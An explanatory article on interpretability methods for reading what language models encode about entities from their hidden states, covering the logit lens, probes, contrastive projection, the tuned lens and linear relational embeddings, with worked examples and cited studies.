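# Reading what a language model knows about an entity from its hidden states, by projection into the vocabulary or by patching back into the model

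## Hidden states, entities and what it means for a model to know a fact

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do so, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word or word fragment in the text. When the text names a person, a city or a company, researchers can often recover facts about that entity from these vectors, including facts the text doesn't state. The most common method is to train a small classifier on the vectors for each kind of fact. Newer methods use the language model itself. Some convert a vector into scores over the model's vocabulary, and others insert the vector into a second run of the model, which then completes a sentence about the entity. It is harder to determine whether a successful reading shows that the model has stored the fact, partly because researchers mean different things when they write that a model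 "knows" something.

### How a transformer builds a hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28. A *hidden state* is the vector that the transformer holds for one token at one layer.

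Each layer has two parts. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Both compute a vector and add it to what is already there, a step that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write as

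$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the attention output and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the MLP output. The equation leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vectors. A hidden state is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the attention and MLP sublayers have added at that position so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this sum, the "residual stream", as a channel that all the components share. Because each layer adds to the sum, information from an early layer can stay available to later ones, but a later layer can also add a fact that the earlier hidden state did not contain.

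To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state of the last token at the last layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. The score of a token $v$, called its logit, is the inner product of the normalised state $h$ with that token's row:

$$z_v = \langle h, W_U[v] \rangle$$

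A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model that answers correctly gives "basketball" the highest score. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so the same multiplication can be applied to a state from an earlier layer or a different token, though the resulting scores may not mean anything.

### Facts as triples, and the last token of a name

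Most studies of factual recall write a fact as a triple of entity, relation and attribute. In (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball), the entity or subject is Michael Jordan, the relation is "plays sport" and the attribute is "basketball". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) traces this format back to 1956. It lets an experimenter hold one member fixed and vary the others. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) uses it to sort a model's candidate answers into attributes that fit the subject and those that fit the relation. For a basketball player, "NBA" and "USA" fit the subject, "tennis" and "golf" fit the relation, and only "basketball" fits both.

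Many people are named Michael and many are named Jordan, so a model has to combine the tokens of "Michael Jordan" before it can look up facts about him, such as his sport. For this reason, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind chose athletes as a test case, using 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players and an open model, Pythia 2.8B.

This combination can happen only at certain positions, because in a model that predicts text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "Michael" therefore cannot depend on the later token "Jordan". The last token of the name is the only name token that can attend to the whole name. Later positions can too, but they also take in the rest of the sentence, including the relation. Researchers therefore usually look at the *subject state*, the hidden state at the last token of the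 entity's name. The model computes this state before it reaches the relation, so any attributes in it are present regardless of the question. Early layers add such attributes even with little context. Google DeepMind's team could still read an athlete's sport fairly accurately when the input was only the name.

Reading only the last token's state has limits, because that state does not in general hold the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a vector that prompts a model to regenerate a name from the state of its last token. In their test set, 87% of names had two or more tokens. The small model Phi-2 reproduced about 64% of the names exactly without the surrounding text, and 93% when it could copy from that text. Averaging the states of all the name's tokens helped. However, the test measures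 only whether the model can spell out the name, and a state may carry a person's sport without carrying enough to reproduce their name.

A subject state also can't reflect the words that come after it. In "Michael Jordan, the Berkeley statistician", the model computes the state at "Jordan" without using "statistician". To avoid this, *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) feeds each sentence to the model twice and reads the state at the name's second appearance.

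The components that contribute most to factual recall also differ between model families. Most of the early evidence came from GPT-style models, in which early MLPs contribute most. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that attention in the earliest layers contributes more than the MLPs in models based on Qwen. This finding doesn't affect the argument for the last token, which depends only on the direction of attention, but the layer at which an attribute becomes readable may differ between families.

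### Three claims behind the word "knows"

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) says that researchers have used the word "knowledge" "somewhat haphazardly" for language models. Saying that a model knows Michael Jordan played basketball can mean that the model can produce the fact, that the attribute "basketball" is present in the subject state, or that the model uses the attribute when it answers. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

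**Production** is a claim about output. A model has *parametric knowledge* of a fact if it can supply it from its weights, without finding it in the prompt. The usual test is a question or a sentence with a gap, and *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) adopts the simplest rule: a model that fills the gap correctly has mastered the fact. The trouble is that a model may fill one gap correctly and fail on a paraphrase. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, deal with this by setting two thresholds. Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers to question $q$ among the model's gradable responses. Then

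$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

The set $E_f$ contains two tasks that reproduce the fact's original context, a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. The set $Q_f$ contains four questions without that context, two of which require the model to name the subject from the attribute. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. A single failed question is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

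A single correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have guessed. If a model chose at random among three sports for a thousand unfamiliar athletes, it would be right about 333 times. Google DeepMind's team kept only athletes for whom the model put more than half its probability on the correct sport, which makes lucky guesses less common but doesn't rule them out.

**Presence** means that an attribute can be recovered from the subject's hidden state, as when "basketball" can be recovered from the vector at "Jordan". A claim of presence always depends on the recovery method. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, treat readability as decodability "under a named reader" and decline to call it belief or knowledge. If a method finds nothing, the attribute may be missing, or it may be present in a form the method cannot detect.

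Some work defines knowledge relative to the method used to read it out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measures how often a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. It compares scores based on the model's token probabilities with scores from a linear classifier trained on the model's hidden states. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, knowledge measured with the classifier was on average 40% higher in relative terms. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that a model's output understates what its hidden states contain, but weaker evidence about subject states in particular. The classifier is given both the question and a candidate answer, so it tests whether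 the correct answer is recognisable once supplied.

**Use** means that the model answers "basketball" because of what the subject state holds. Reading the state cannot establish this causal claim. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a classifier on hidden states measures whether information is available, not whether the model relies on it. The evidence has to come from interventions. When Geva and colleagues blocked the final position of a prompt from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct attribute fell by up to 60%. Hernandez and colleagues edited subject states directly. In one example, a model that had given Miles Davis's instrument as the trumpet answered with the guitar after the edit.

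In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a model may produce an attribute that the subject's hidden state doesn't contain. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads which extract an attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so "basketball" could enter the computation after the subject state is complete. A model could also rely on the relation alone. Chughtai and colleagues describe heads that respond to "plays the sport of" by raising the scores of many sports at once, whoever the athlete is, so a common sport might score highest with little contribution from the name. Hernandez and colleagues report relations, such as a company's chief executive, for which the model answers correctly but no linear function they tried could recover the answer from the subject state. The attribute may still have been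 present in that state in a form those functions could not read.

Ruscio and Thompson studied cases where a model's hidden states contain the correct answer but the model doesn't output it, though they looked at the final token of the prompt rather than at the name. In a substantial fraction of wrong answers, they could decode the first token of the correct answer from intermediate layers. The margin between the correct token's logit and that of its strongest rival determines the output. A model could carry a clear signal for "basketball" as Jordan's sport and still answer "baseball", which he played in the minor leagues in 1994, because the logit for "baseball" was slightly higher.

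A subject state can also contain an attribute that the model doesn't use in its answer. Chughtai and colleagues found an attention head in Pythia 2.8B that extracted "basketball" from the name even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The head copied the attribute from the subject state to the position where the model makes its prediction, although the correct answer doesn't depend on it. The attribute in the subject state can also go unused when the question is about sport, because if the prompt has already mentioned that Jordan plays basketball, the model can copy the word from there.

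Use depends on presence more than production does, because a model cannot use an attribute that the state lacks. However, it can use an attribute that a particular reader misses, if the state encodes that attribute nonlinearly. Use also does not guarantee a correct answer. An attention head that reads "basketball" from the subject state and raises its logit has used the attribute, even if the increase is too small for "basketball" to outrank "baseball".

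### Trained probes and their costs

A *trained probe* is a classifier or regression that predicts an attribute from hidden states. It is trained on the subject states of many entities at one layer, each labelled with the attribute, such as an athlete's sport. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned from the labels and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The experimenter then tests the probe on entities left out of the training set, because a probe with enough parameters can memorise its examples. Google DeepMind's team trained a logistic regression on the last name token and found good test accuracy by layer 6, where their linear readings of the sport were right about 90% of the time. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing a probe with one trained on randomly assigned labels. If both do equally well, the accuracy may be due more to the probe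 than to the hidden states. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent, but this inference fails when the probe is too simple to detect the property in the form the model encodes it.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) identifies two practical limitations of probing. Each attribute needs its own labelled data, so a probe for sports cannot identify birthplaces or employers, and researchers must know which attributes to look for before they can train a probe. A probe can also output only the classes in its training set, so one trained on baseball, basketball and football must assign one of these sports to the golfer Tiger Woods and to the physicist Stephen Hawking. Methods that use the model's own vocabulary do not have this restriction. When Chughtai and colleagues took the weights of a "sport"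 attention head and read its output through the unembedding matrix, with no training, Hawking's name yielded no sport.

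## Projecting the subject state straight onto the vocabulary

The simplest way to project a hidden state from the middle of the network onto the vocabulary is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it came from the last layer. This gives every token a score without any training or change to the model's run. Studies of factual recall have found that when the hidden state is taken at an entity's name, the highest-scoring tokens are often related to the entity. The answer to a specific question about the entity tends to rank much lower.

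### The logit lens

Barez and colleagues trace this method, the *logit lens*, to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. For a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h))$$

where norm is the normalisation that the model applies after its last layer. As a small example, suppose that a model has only four tokens and hidden states of three numbers, and that the normalised state at "Jordan" is (2, 1, 0).

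| Token | Token vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.64 |
| Chicago | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| baseball | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.03 |

The score for "basketball" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. The softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1. Some token always ranks first, even when the state has little to do with any word in the vocabulary. Without normalisation, the probabilities would also depend on the length of the state. Doubling the state to (4, 2, 0) would leave the order unchanged but raise the probability of "basketball" from 0.64 to 0.86. Comparing ranks instead of probabilities avoids this problem.

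The logit lens can work because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the direction for a given word similar from layer to layer. This isn't guaranteed. A network could rotate the state at every layer and undo the rotation at the end, which would leave its answers unchanged but make the logit lens return nonsense. How well the lens works therefore varies between models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

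Researchers mostly use the lens to follow a model's next-word prediction through the layers, for example to see whether a model answering in another language predicts English words at intermediate layers. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to produce its output at that layer. At the end of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word to predict is the attribute itself, "basketball". At "Jordan", however, the next word might be "plays" or "is", so the top tokens for a subject state mix likely next words with words about the entity. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gives an example from Phi-2 in which the top tokens at "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" were words such as "is" and "was", with nothing about the country.

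### How many of the top tokens relate to the entity

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much information about an entity builds up in its subject state. They sampled 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. The top tokens were often informative. At layer 22 of GPT-J, those for the American football player Joe Montana included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", and those for the pianist Ferruccio Busoni included "music", "piano" and "composition".

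To measure this across all the entities, they defined an *attributes rate*. For each entity, they retrieved 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with BM25, a standard keyword search algorithm. They kept the paragraphs that had the entity's exact name in the text or in a title, which left about 58 per entity for GPT-2. They then split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words, and tokens shorter than three characters. The resulting set $A_s$ for an entity $s$ contained 1,154 tokens on average for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J. If $T_{50}^{\ell}(s)$ is the set of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at layer $\ell$, the attributes rate is

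$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50}^{\ell}(s) \cap A_s|}{50}$$

A random set of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would score about 2%. At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, or about 25 of the top 50 tokens. In the middle and upper layers, the rate was much lower at the first token of the name, at the token after the name and at the end of the prompt.

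Little of this comes from the name's tokens alone. When Geva and colleagues averaged the starting vectors of those tokens and projected the result, the attributes rate was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The best single token gave higher rates, 19.3% and 28.6%, presumably because a token such as "iPod" is informative by itself.

They then tested which parts of the network add the related words. They cancelled either the MLP updates or the attention updates to the subject state in ten consecutive layers, and measured the attributes rate again at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLP updates reduced the rate by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. These reductions are relative, so an 88% reduction from a rate of 50% would leave about 6%.

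The attributes rate could rise because later layers add attributes, or because they convert attributes already in the state into a form that the unembedding matrix picks up. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection is less accurate in early layers, but they doubt that this explains the whole trend. The rate is low for the starting vectors, and it keeps rising in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. The MLP experiment is stronger evidence because it compares readings taken at the same layer. However, cancelling ten layers of updates may also put the state into a form that the remaining layers don't normally handle, which could account for part of the fall.

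Later work complicates the account of where the related words come from. Choe and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using a separate language model to give credit for tokens close in meaning to a candidate. They found that the early attention layers were important in Qwen models and in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but not in one with 8 billion, so the difference isn't simply between model families. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for alternative sequences of layers that could build a subject state good enough for the model to recall the fact, and found them in 80.1% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. A large effect from cancelling one block of layers therefore doesn't mean that the facts are stored only there.

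### Where the requested attribute ranks

An attributes rate of 50% doesn't show whether the answer to a particular question is among the top tokens. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the top tokens could be full of words about music and technology but not include "Apple". Geva and colleagues therefore also tracked the specific attribute that correctly completes each prompt. They first looked for it at the point where the model retrieves it.

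This retrieval happens mainly through attention. Geva and colleagues projected each attention sublayer's update at the prompt's last token onto the vocabulary, and counted an "extraction event" whenever the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one layer produced such an event for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP updates. When they blocked attention from the last token to the name, GPT-2's extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2%. Extraction also depends on the related words that build up in the subject state. Giving the attention sublayers an early-layer version of that state, from before most of those words had accumulated, reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

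For each extraction event, they also looked up the answer's rank in the logit-lens reading of the subject state. The average rank was 999.5, whereas in the attention update the same token ranked first by definition. In a vocabulary of about 50,000, a token ranked near 1,000 scores higher than about 98% of the others, but someone reading only the top 50 would miss it.

The average rank of 999.5 shows that the model isn't simply copying the top token of the subject state into its prediction. But that rank may not be typical, because a few very poor ranks can pull up the average. Nine answers at rank 10 and one at rank 9,905 would also average 999.5, so the average doesn't show how often the answer was in the top 50.

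A low rank also doesn't mean that the attribute is weakly present, because each attention head multiplies the subject state by its own learned matrix, not by the unembedding matrix. Suppose that the state in the four-token example had a fourth number, 5, and that every token vector had a 0 in that place. The logit lens would give the same scores as before. An attention head could still copy the 5 into the first two places, which would add 10 to the score of "basketball" and only 5 to those of "Chicago" and "baseball". In a real model, few directions would score exactly zero for every token, but an attribute can slightly raise the scores of thousands of tokens without bringing its own name near the top. A high rank for the correct attribute is therefore reasonable evidence that the state contains it, but a low rank is poor evidence that it doesn't. *PatchLens* likewise warns that information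 the model relies on may not appear as a top-ranked token.

### Adding up the contributions to an answer

Vocabulary projection can also show how separate parts of the network combine to produce the answer. The final hidden state is a sum, so its projection is a sum as well. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the starting vector and all the outputs that attention heads and MLPs have added at the last token of the prompt, then, apart from normalisation, the score of a token $v$ is

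$$z_v = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \langle c_j, W_U[v] \rangle$$

*Direct logit attribution* reports each of these terms separately. Chughtai and colleagues also split each attention head's term by the tokens the head drew its information from, to measure how much of its support for "basketball" came from "Michael Jordan" and how much from "plays the sport of".

They applied the method to Pythia 2.8B with hand-written prompts for which the correct attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. They defined a *subject head* as one whose average contribution from the name was more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and a *relation head* as the reverse. *Mixed heads* drew on both. The MLPs at the last token mostly raised the scores of many attributes that fit the relation, without favoring the correct one.

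Chughtai and colleagues describe this process as additive, because several contributions together favour the answer more reliably than any one of them does. For example, suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "NBA" and "USA", and the relation heads add 2 to those of "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". "Basketball" then has a score of 4 and the other four tokens have a score of 2. A softmax over these five gives "basketball" a probability of about 0.65, even though each set of heads raised two other tokens by the same amount.

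This helps to explain how a model can answer correctly when the attribute ranks low in the subject state. The relation raises the scores of sports in general, so the name only has to raise basketball above other sports. When a researcher projects the subject state alone, "basketball" is also ranked against teams, places, first names and likely next words. Restricting the comparison to sports would be closer to what the model does, but the researcher would have to choose the categories in advance, as with a trained probe.

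Information about the entity can also come from tokens other than the subject. In the mixed heads, the contribution from the relation tokens often favoured the correct attribute too. Chughtai and colleagues think this is because information about the subject had already moved to those tokens, though they did not study the transfer in detail. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but their dataset was small, and preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

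### Subtracting one state from another

Common words can crowd out the informative ones even at the end of a prompt. Tuomi compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2. At intermediate layers, the logit lens gave similar top tokens for both, such as "not" and "more", and nothing to indicate that one was about food and the other about an animal. Tuomi therefore subtracts one hidden state from the other before projecting:

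$$\Delta z = W_U (h_A - h_B)$$

Subtracting one state from another cancels anything they share. In the four-token example, suppose Jordan's state is (2, 1, 4), so that "the" scores 4 and outranks "basketball". If the state for an unfamiliar name is (1, 0, 4), subtracting it from Jordan's leaves (1, 1, 0), which gives "basketball" a score of 2, "Chicago" and "baseball" 1 each, and "the" 0. For the real prompts, subtracting the cold-dog state from the hot-dog state gave "delicious" and "flavor".

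The result depends on the second prompt. Subtracting a baseball player's state from Jordan's would bring out different attributes than subtracting a physicist's. Small differences in wording also matter. When Tuomi wrote the first word of one dog prompt in lower case and left the other unchanged, the best food-related token at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12.

The prompts "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" test the last token of an entity's name directly. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both, so that prediction cancels in the difference between their hidden states at "Japan". In the upper layers, the remaining difference gave "capitals" and "city" for the first prompt and "currencies" and "denomination" for the second. The subject state can reflect the relation because the relation comes before the name in these prompts, but the top tokens described the kind of answer, not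 the answer itself. City names such as "Tokyo" and currency names such as "yen" appeared one token later, at "is".

Tuomi also compared real people with invented ones, using prompts such as "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" and "Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the". Phi-2 completed both confidently, crediting Tesla with the Tesla coil and Vogelkirche with the first practical electric motor. At layer 28, the difference gave "alternating" and "electric" on Tesla's side but only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von", on Vogelkirche's. Because the names differ in length, which could have distorted the result, Tuomi repeated the test with an invented Halvard Kessler, whose name has as many tokens as Nikola Tesla, Marie Curie and Isaac Newton each have. The real names again gave related words, such as "gravity" for Newton, while Kessler's gave name fragments and unrelated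 words.

The model's confidence would not always have separated the real entities from the invented ones. When asked for a mountain's height, Phi-2 was almost as certain about the fictional Mount Silverhorn as about New Zealand's Mount Cook. The entropy of its next-token prediction, a measure of uncertainty, was 2.36 for Silverhorn and 2.14 for Cook. The difference between their hidden states, projected onto the vocabulary, gave "volcano" and "climbers" for Cook but only numbers for Silverhorn.

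These examples suggest that a model can give a confident answer about an entity without having any facts about it. They are weaker evidence about subject states, because Tuomi took the hidden states from the end of each prompt, where the model was already preparing its answer. Subtraction also hides anything the two states have in common. If both inventors' prompts had produced words about electrical devices, those words would have cancelled. Tuomi partly addressed this by subtracting a generic prompt about "a person" instead, and Vogelkirche's state still gave only pieces of the name. The published cases are the most illustrative of several hundred readings, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

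The top-ranked words also vary between models that differ only in their random starting weights. Tuomi tested four contrasts, such as hot against cold, on five such versions of Pythia 410M. The average overlap between their top-ten lists was 0.08, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Yet in all 20 combinations of model and contrast, the difference favoured words for the expected concept over words for its opposite. This is a reason to test facts about entities by comparing the correct attribute with fixed alternatives instead of relying on the top-ranked tokens.

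### Single tokens, early layers and near misses

Each of these projections scores one token at a time, but many attributes take several tokens to write. Geva and colleagues treated the first token as the attribute, so "Wash" could stand for "Washington". This is reasonable when few other answers begin the same way, but "New" could begin New York, New Zealand or New Orleans. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language models that yield to a majority, scores an entity by the best rank among the first tokens of its content words, skipping uninformative words such as "University" and "Republic". This gives longer names more chances of a good rank. The single-token limit also matters when the aim is to identify the entity itself. Morand and colleagues argue that the logit lens can't properly link a state to a whole name such as "Eiffel Tower".

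Readings from early layers are especially unreliable. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2, just past the middle of the network, included "Jr", "Clarence" and "Architects". By layer 35 they included "NHL" and "Hockey". The information may have been there earlier in another form. Google DeepMind's linear probe could identify an athlete's sport by layer 6 of Pythia 2.8B, though that was a different model and a simpler question.

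*Density Field State Space Models* (2026) compares a classifier with the logit lens within one model, Mamba-2, which is not a transformer but also has a hidden state at each layer. At layer 3, the classifier identified whether a prompt was about capitals, languages, chemical elements, writers or colours with 94% accuracy, while the lens gave fragments such as "dust" and "undle". At layer 33, the classifier's accuracy was 98% and the lens gave "located", "author" and "symbol". These words still indicate only the kind of fact, and the correct capital city ranked no higher than third at any layer.

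One explanation is that intermediate states don't use the same coordinates as the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that a transformer's hidden state reaches token coordinates only very late. Its test projected the output of a component in the middle of the network through the unembedding matrix and compared the result with what the receiving component responds to. The correlation was −0.02, which would wrongly suggest that the two components were unconnected. Fitted projections, such as the tuned lens, relation-specific maps and the Jacobian lens, are meant to correct for this mismatch.

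An attribute can also be too weak to stand out, even if it is in the right coordinates. Tuomi uses a threshold for the share of a vector's squared length that must lie along a token's direction before the token stands out from chance matches:

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The threshold is 0.89% for Phi-2 and would be about 1.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 entries. Shares along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100%, so at most about 70 unrelated attributes could pass GPT-2's threshold at once. There are far more facts than that about a well-known country or person, and the state also has to carry grammar and the next-word prediction.

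A signal too weak to show up in the projection can still be detected by other means. Projecting the difference between the states at "dog" in "hot dog" and "cold dog" put no food word in the top ten for Pythia 1.4B or Qwen2.5 1.5B, but a linear probe trained on other food and animal nouns classified the hot dog as food with near-certainty in both models. A token with a long vector can also rank first without matching the state closely. In the four-token example, doubling the vector for "Chicago" to (2, 0, 0) would raise its score to 4 and put it ahead of "basketball" without changing its direction. In Phi-2, "fried" ranked first at "dog" with a share of only 0.6%, below the threshold.

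A top-ranked token may also be related to the entity without being true of it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attributes rate doesn't distinguish true tokens from merely related ones, because it counts "Bangkok" as an attribute if any retrieved paragraph mentions it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar problem with models' answers. Wrong answers that come from a strong association with the subject arise through internal processes similar to those behind correct answers, so they are harder to detect than wrong answers with no such association.

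At layer 35 of GPT-2, Messier's list contained the Rangers, the Canucks and the Oilers, the three NHL teams he played for, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, for whom he never played. Someone who didn't know his career couldn't tell from the list which teams were his. To show that the state holds which teams a player played for, a study would have to test whether players' own teams consistently outrank other teams in the same league. The attributes rate doesn't measure this.

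## Projections fitted to the model or to a relation

If a hidden state in the middle of the network uses different coordinates from the output, a researcher can translate it with a linear map before applying the unembedding matrix. The scores then come from

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(M h + c))$$

where $M$ is a matrix and $c$ is a constant vector. The logit lens is the special case in which $M$ leaves the state unchanged and $c$ is zero. The tuned lens learns $M$ and $c$ by training them to predict the model's output. The linear relational embedding, the Jacobian lens and the entity lens compute their maps from the model's derivatives, which measure how much a small change in the hidden state would change the output. These methods need far fewer labels than a trained probe, or none at all, but a high-ranking token means something different in each of them.

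### The tuned lens

The tuned lens has a separate $M$ and $c$ for every layer. Training on a large body of text adjusts them to bring that layer's readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction at the same position. This requires no entity labels, because the training target is the model's own output. In GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, each layer's matrix has about 16.8 million trained parameters.

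This training target is poorly suited to subject states, because the output at a name predicts the next word. If the model predicts "plays" after "Jordan", a tuned lens that matched the output perfectly would return "plays" at every layer, even if the state at "Jordan" contained "basketball".

A similar problem appeared when Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their prompts required an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens returned "red" from about 38% of the way through the network, while the logit lens returned "Mars" in later layers and then "red". Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word the answer will be, and then returns the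 most likely word of that kind.

They also found that the trained matrix had almost no effect in roughly the first third of the network. In those layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of the constant $c$. Since $c$ is the same for every input, it carries no information about the entity.

### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez and colleagues estimated a separate map, called a *linear relational embedding*, for each relation. The map for "plays the instrument" should turn the hidden state for the subject "Miles Davis" into a vector that the unembedding matrix decodes as "trumpet".

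Let $F(s)$ be everything that the model does after the subject state. It takes the state $s$ at some layer of a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", and returns the final hidden state $o$ from which the model predicts the next word. $F$ is highly nonlinear, but near any one reference subject $s_i$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i)$$

The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ at $s_i$. Each of its entries gives the rate at which one number in the output changes with one number in the subject state. Multiplying out and averaging over $n$ reference subjects gives

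$$o \approx W s + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

Hernandez and colleagues used eight subjects per relation. The prompt for each subject began with the other seven and their answers, so that the model would be likely to give the right kind of answer.

In practice, $W$ points in a useful direction but is too small. The model normalises its hidden states, so a change in the size of the subject state doesn't produce a matching change in the size of the output, and local derivatives underestimate the difference between two subjects. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual change in the output from one subject to another with the change that $W$ predicted, the actual change was about 2.5 times as large for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for capital cities. They therefore multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater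 than 1:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) show that without this correction, the map can return nearly the same answer for every subject. They also put $\beta$ into the constant, so the approximation becomes the average of $F(s_i) + \beta J_i (s - s_i)$. The problem occurs when the first term, which is the same for every subject, dominates. Suppose most of the reference athletes play basketball, so the first term gives "basketball" a score of 3 and "tennis" a score of 1. For Roger Federer, the second term might subtract 0.5 from "basketball" and add 1 to "tennis" before scaling by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are 2.5 and 2, and the map wrongly returns "basketball". With $\beta = 2.25$, they are about 1.9 and 3.3, and it returns "tennis".

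Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta = 2.25$ for GPT-J. They measured success by *faithfulness*, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. Averaged over 47 relations, faithfulness was 17% with $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the constant, 43% with $\beta = 1$, and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$. It fell to 52% with $\beta = 5$.

Faithfulness measures whether a map's answer agrees with the model's, even when the model is wrong. If a model wrongly answered that Michael Jordan's sport was baseball, a faithful map would also return "baseball". This distinction matters little for the GPT-J results, because Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model answered correctly. Rohweder and colleagues also kept the wrong answers.

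Faithfulness varies greatly between relations. In GPT-J it exceeded 60% for almost half of them. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% for a country's capital (21 of 24 countries) and 7.5% for a person's father. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest faithfulness in GPT-J had names of people or companies as answers. They suggest that the set of possible answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

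Two of their checks fit the earlier evidence that the layers add attributes to a name before the model processes any question. The maps worked about as well on states from a prompt containing only the name, but much worse on the name's starting vector.

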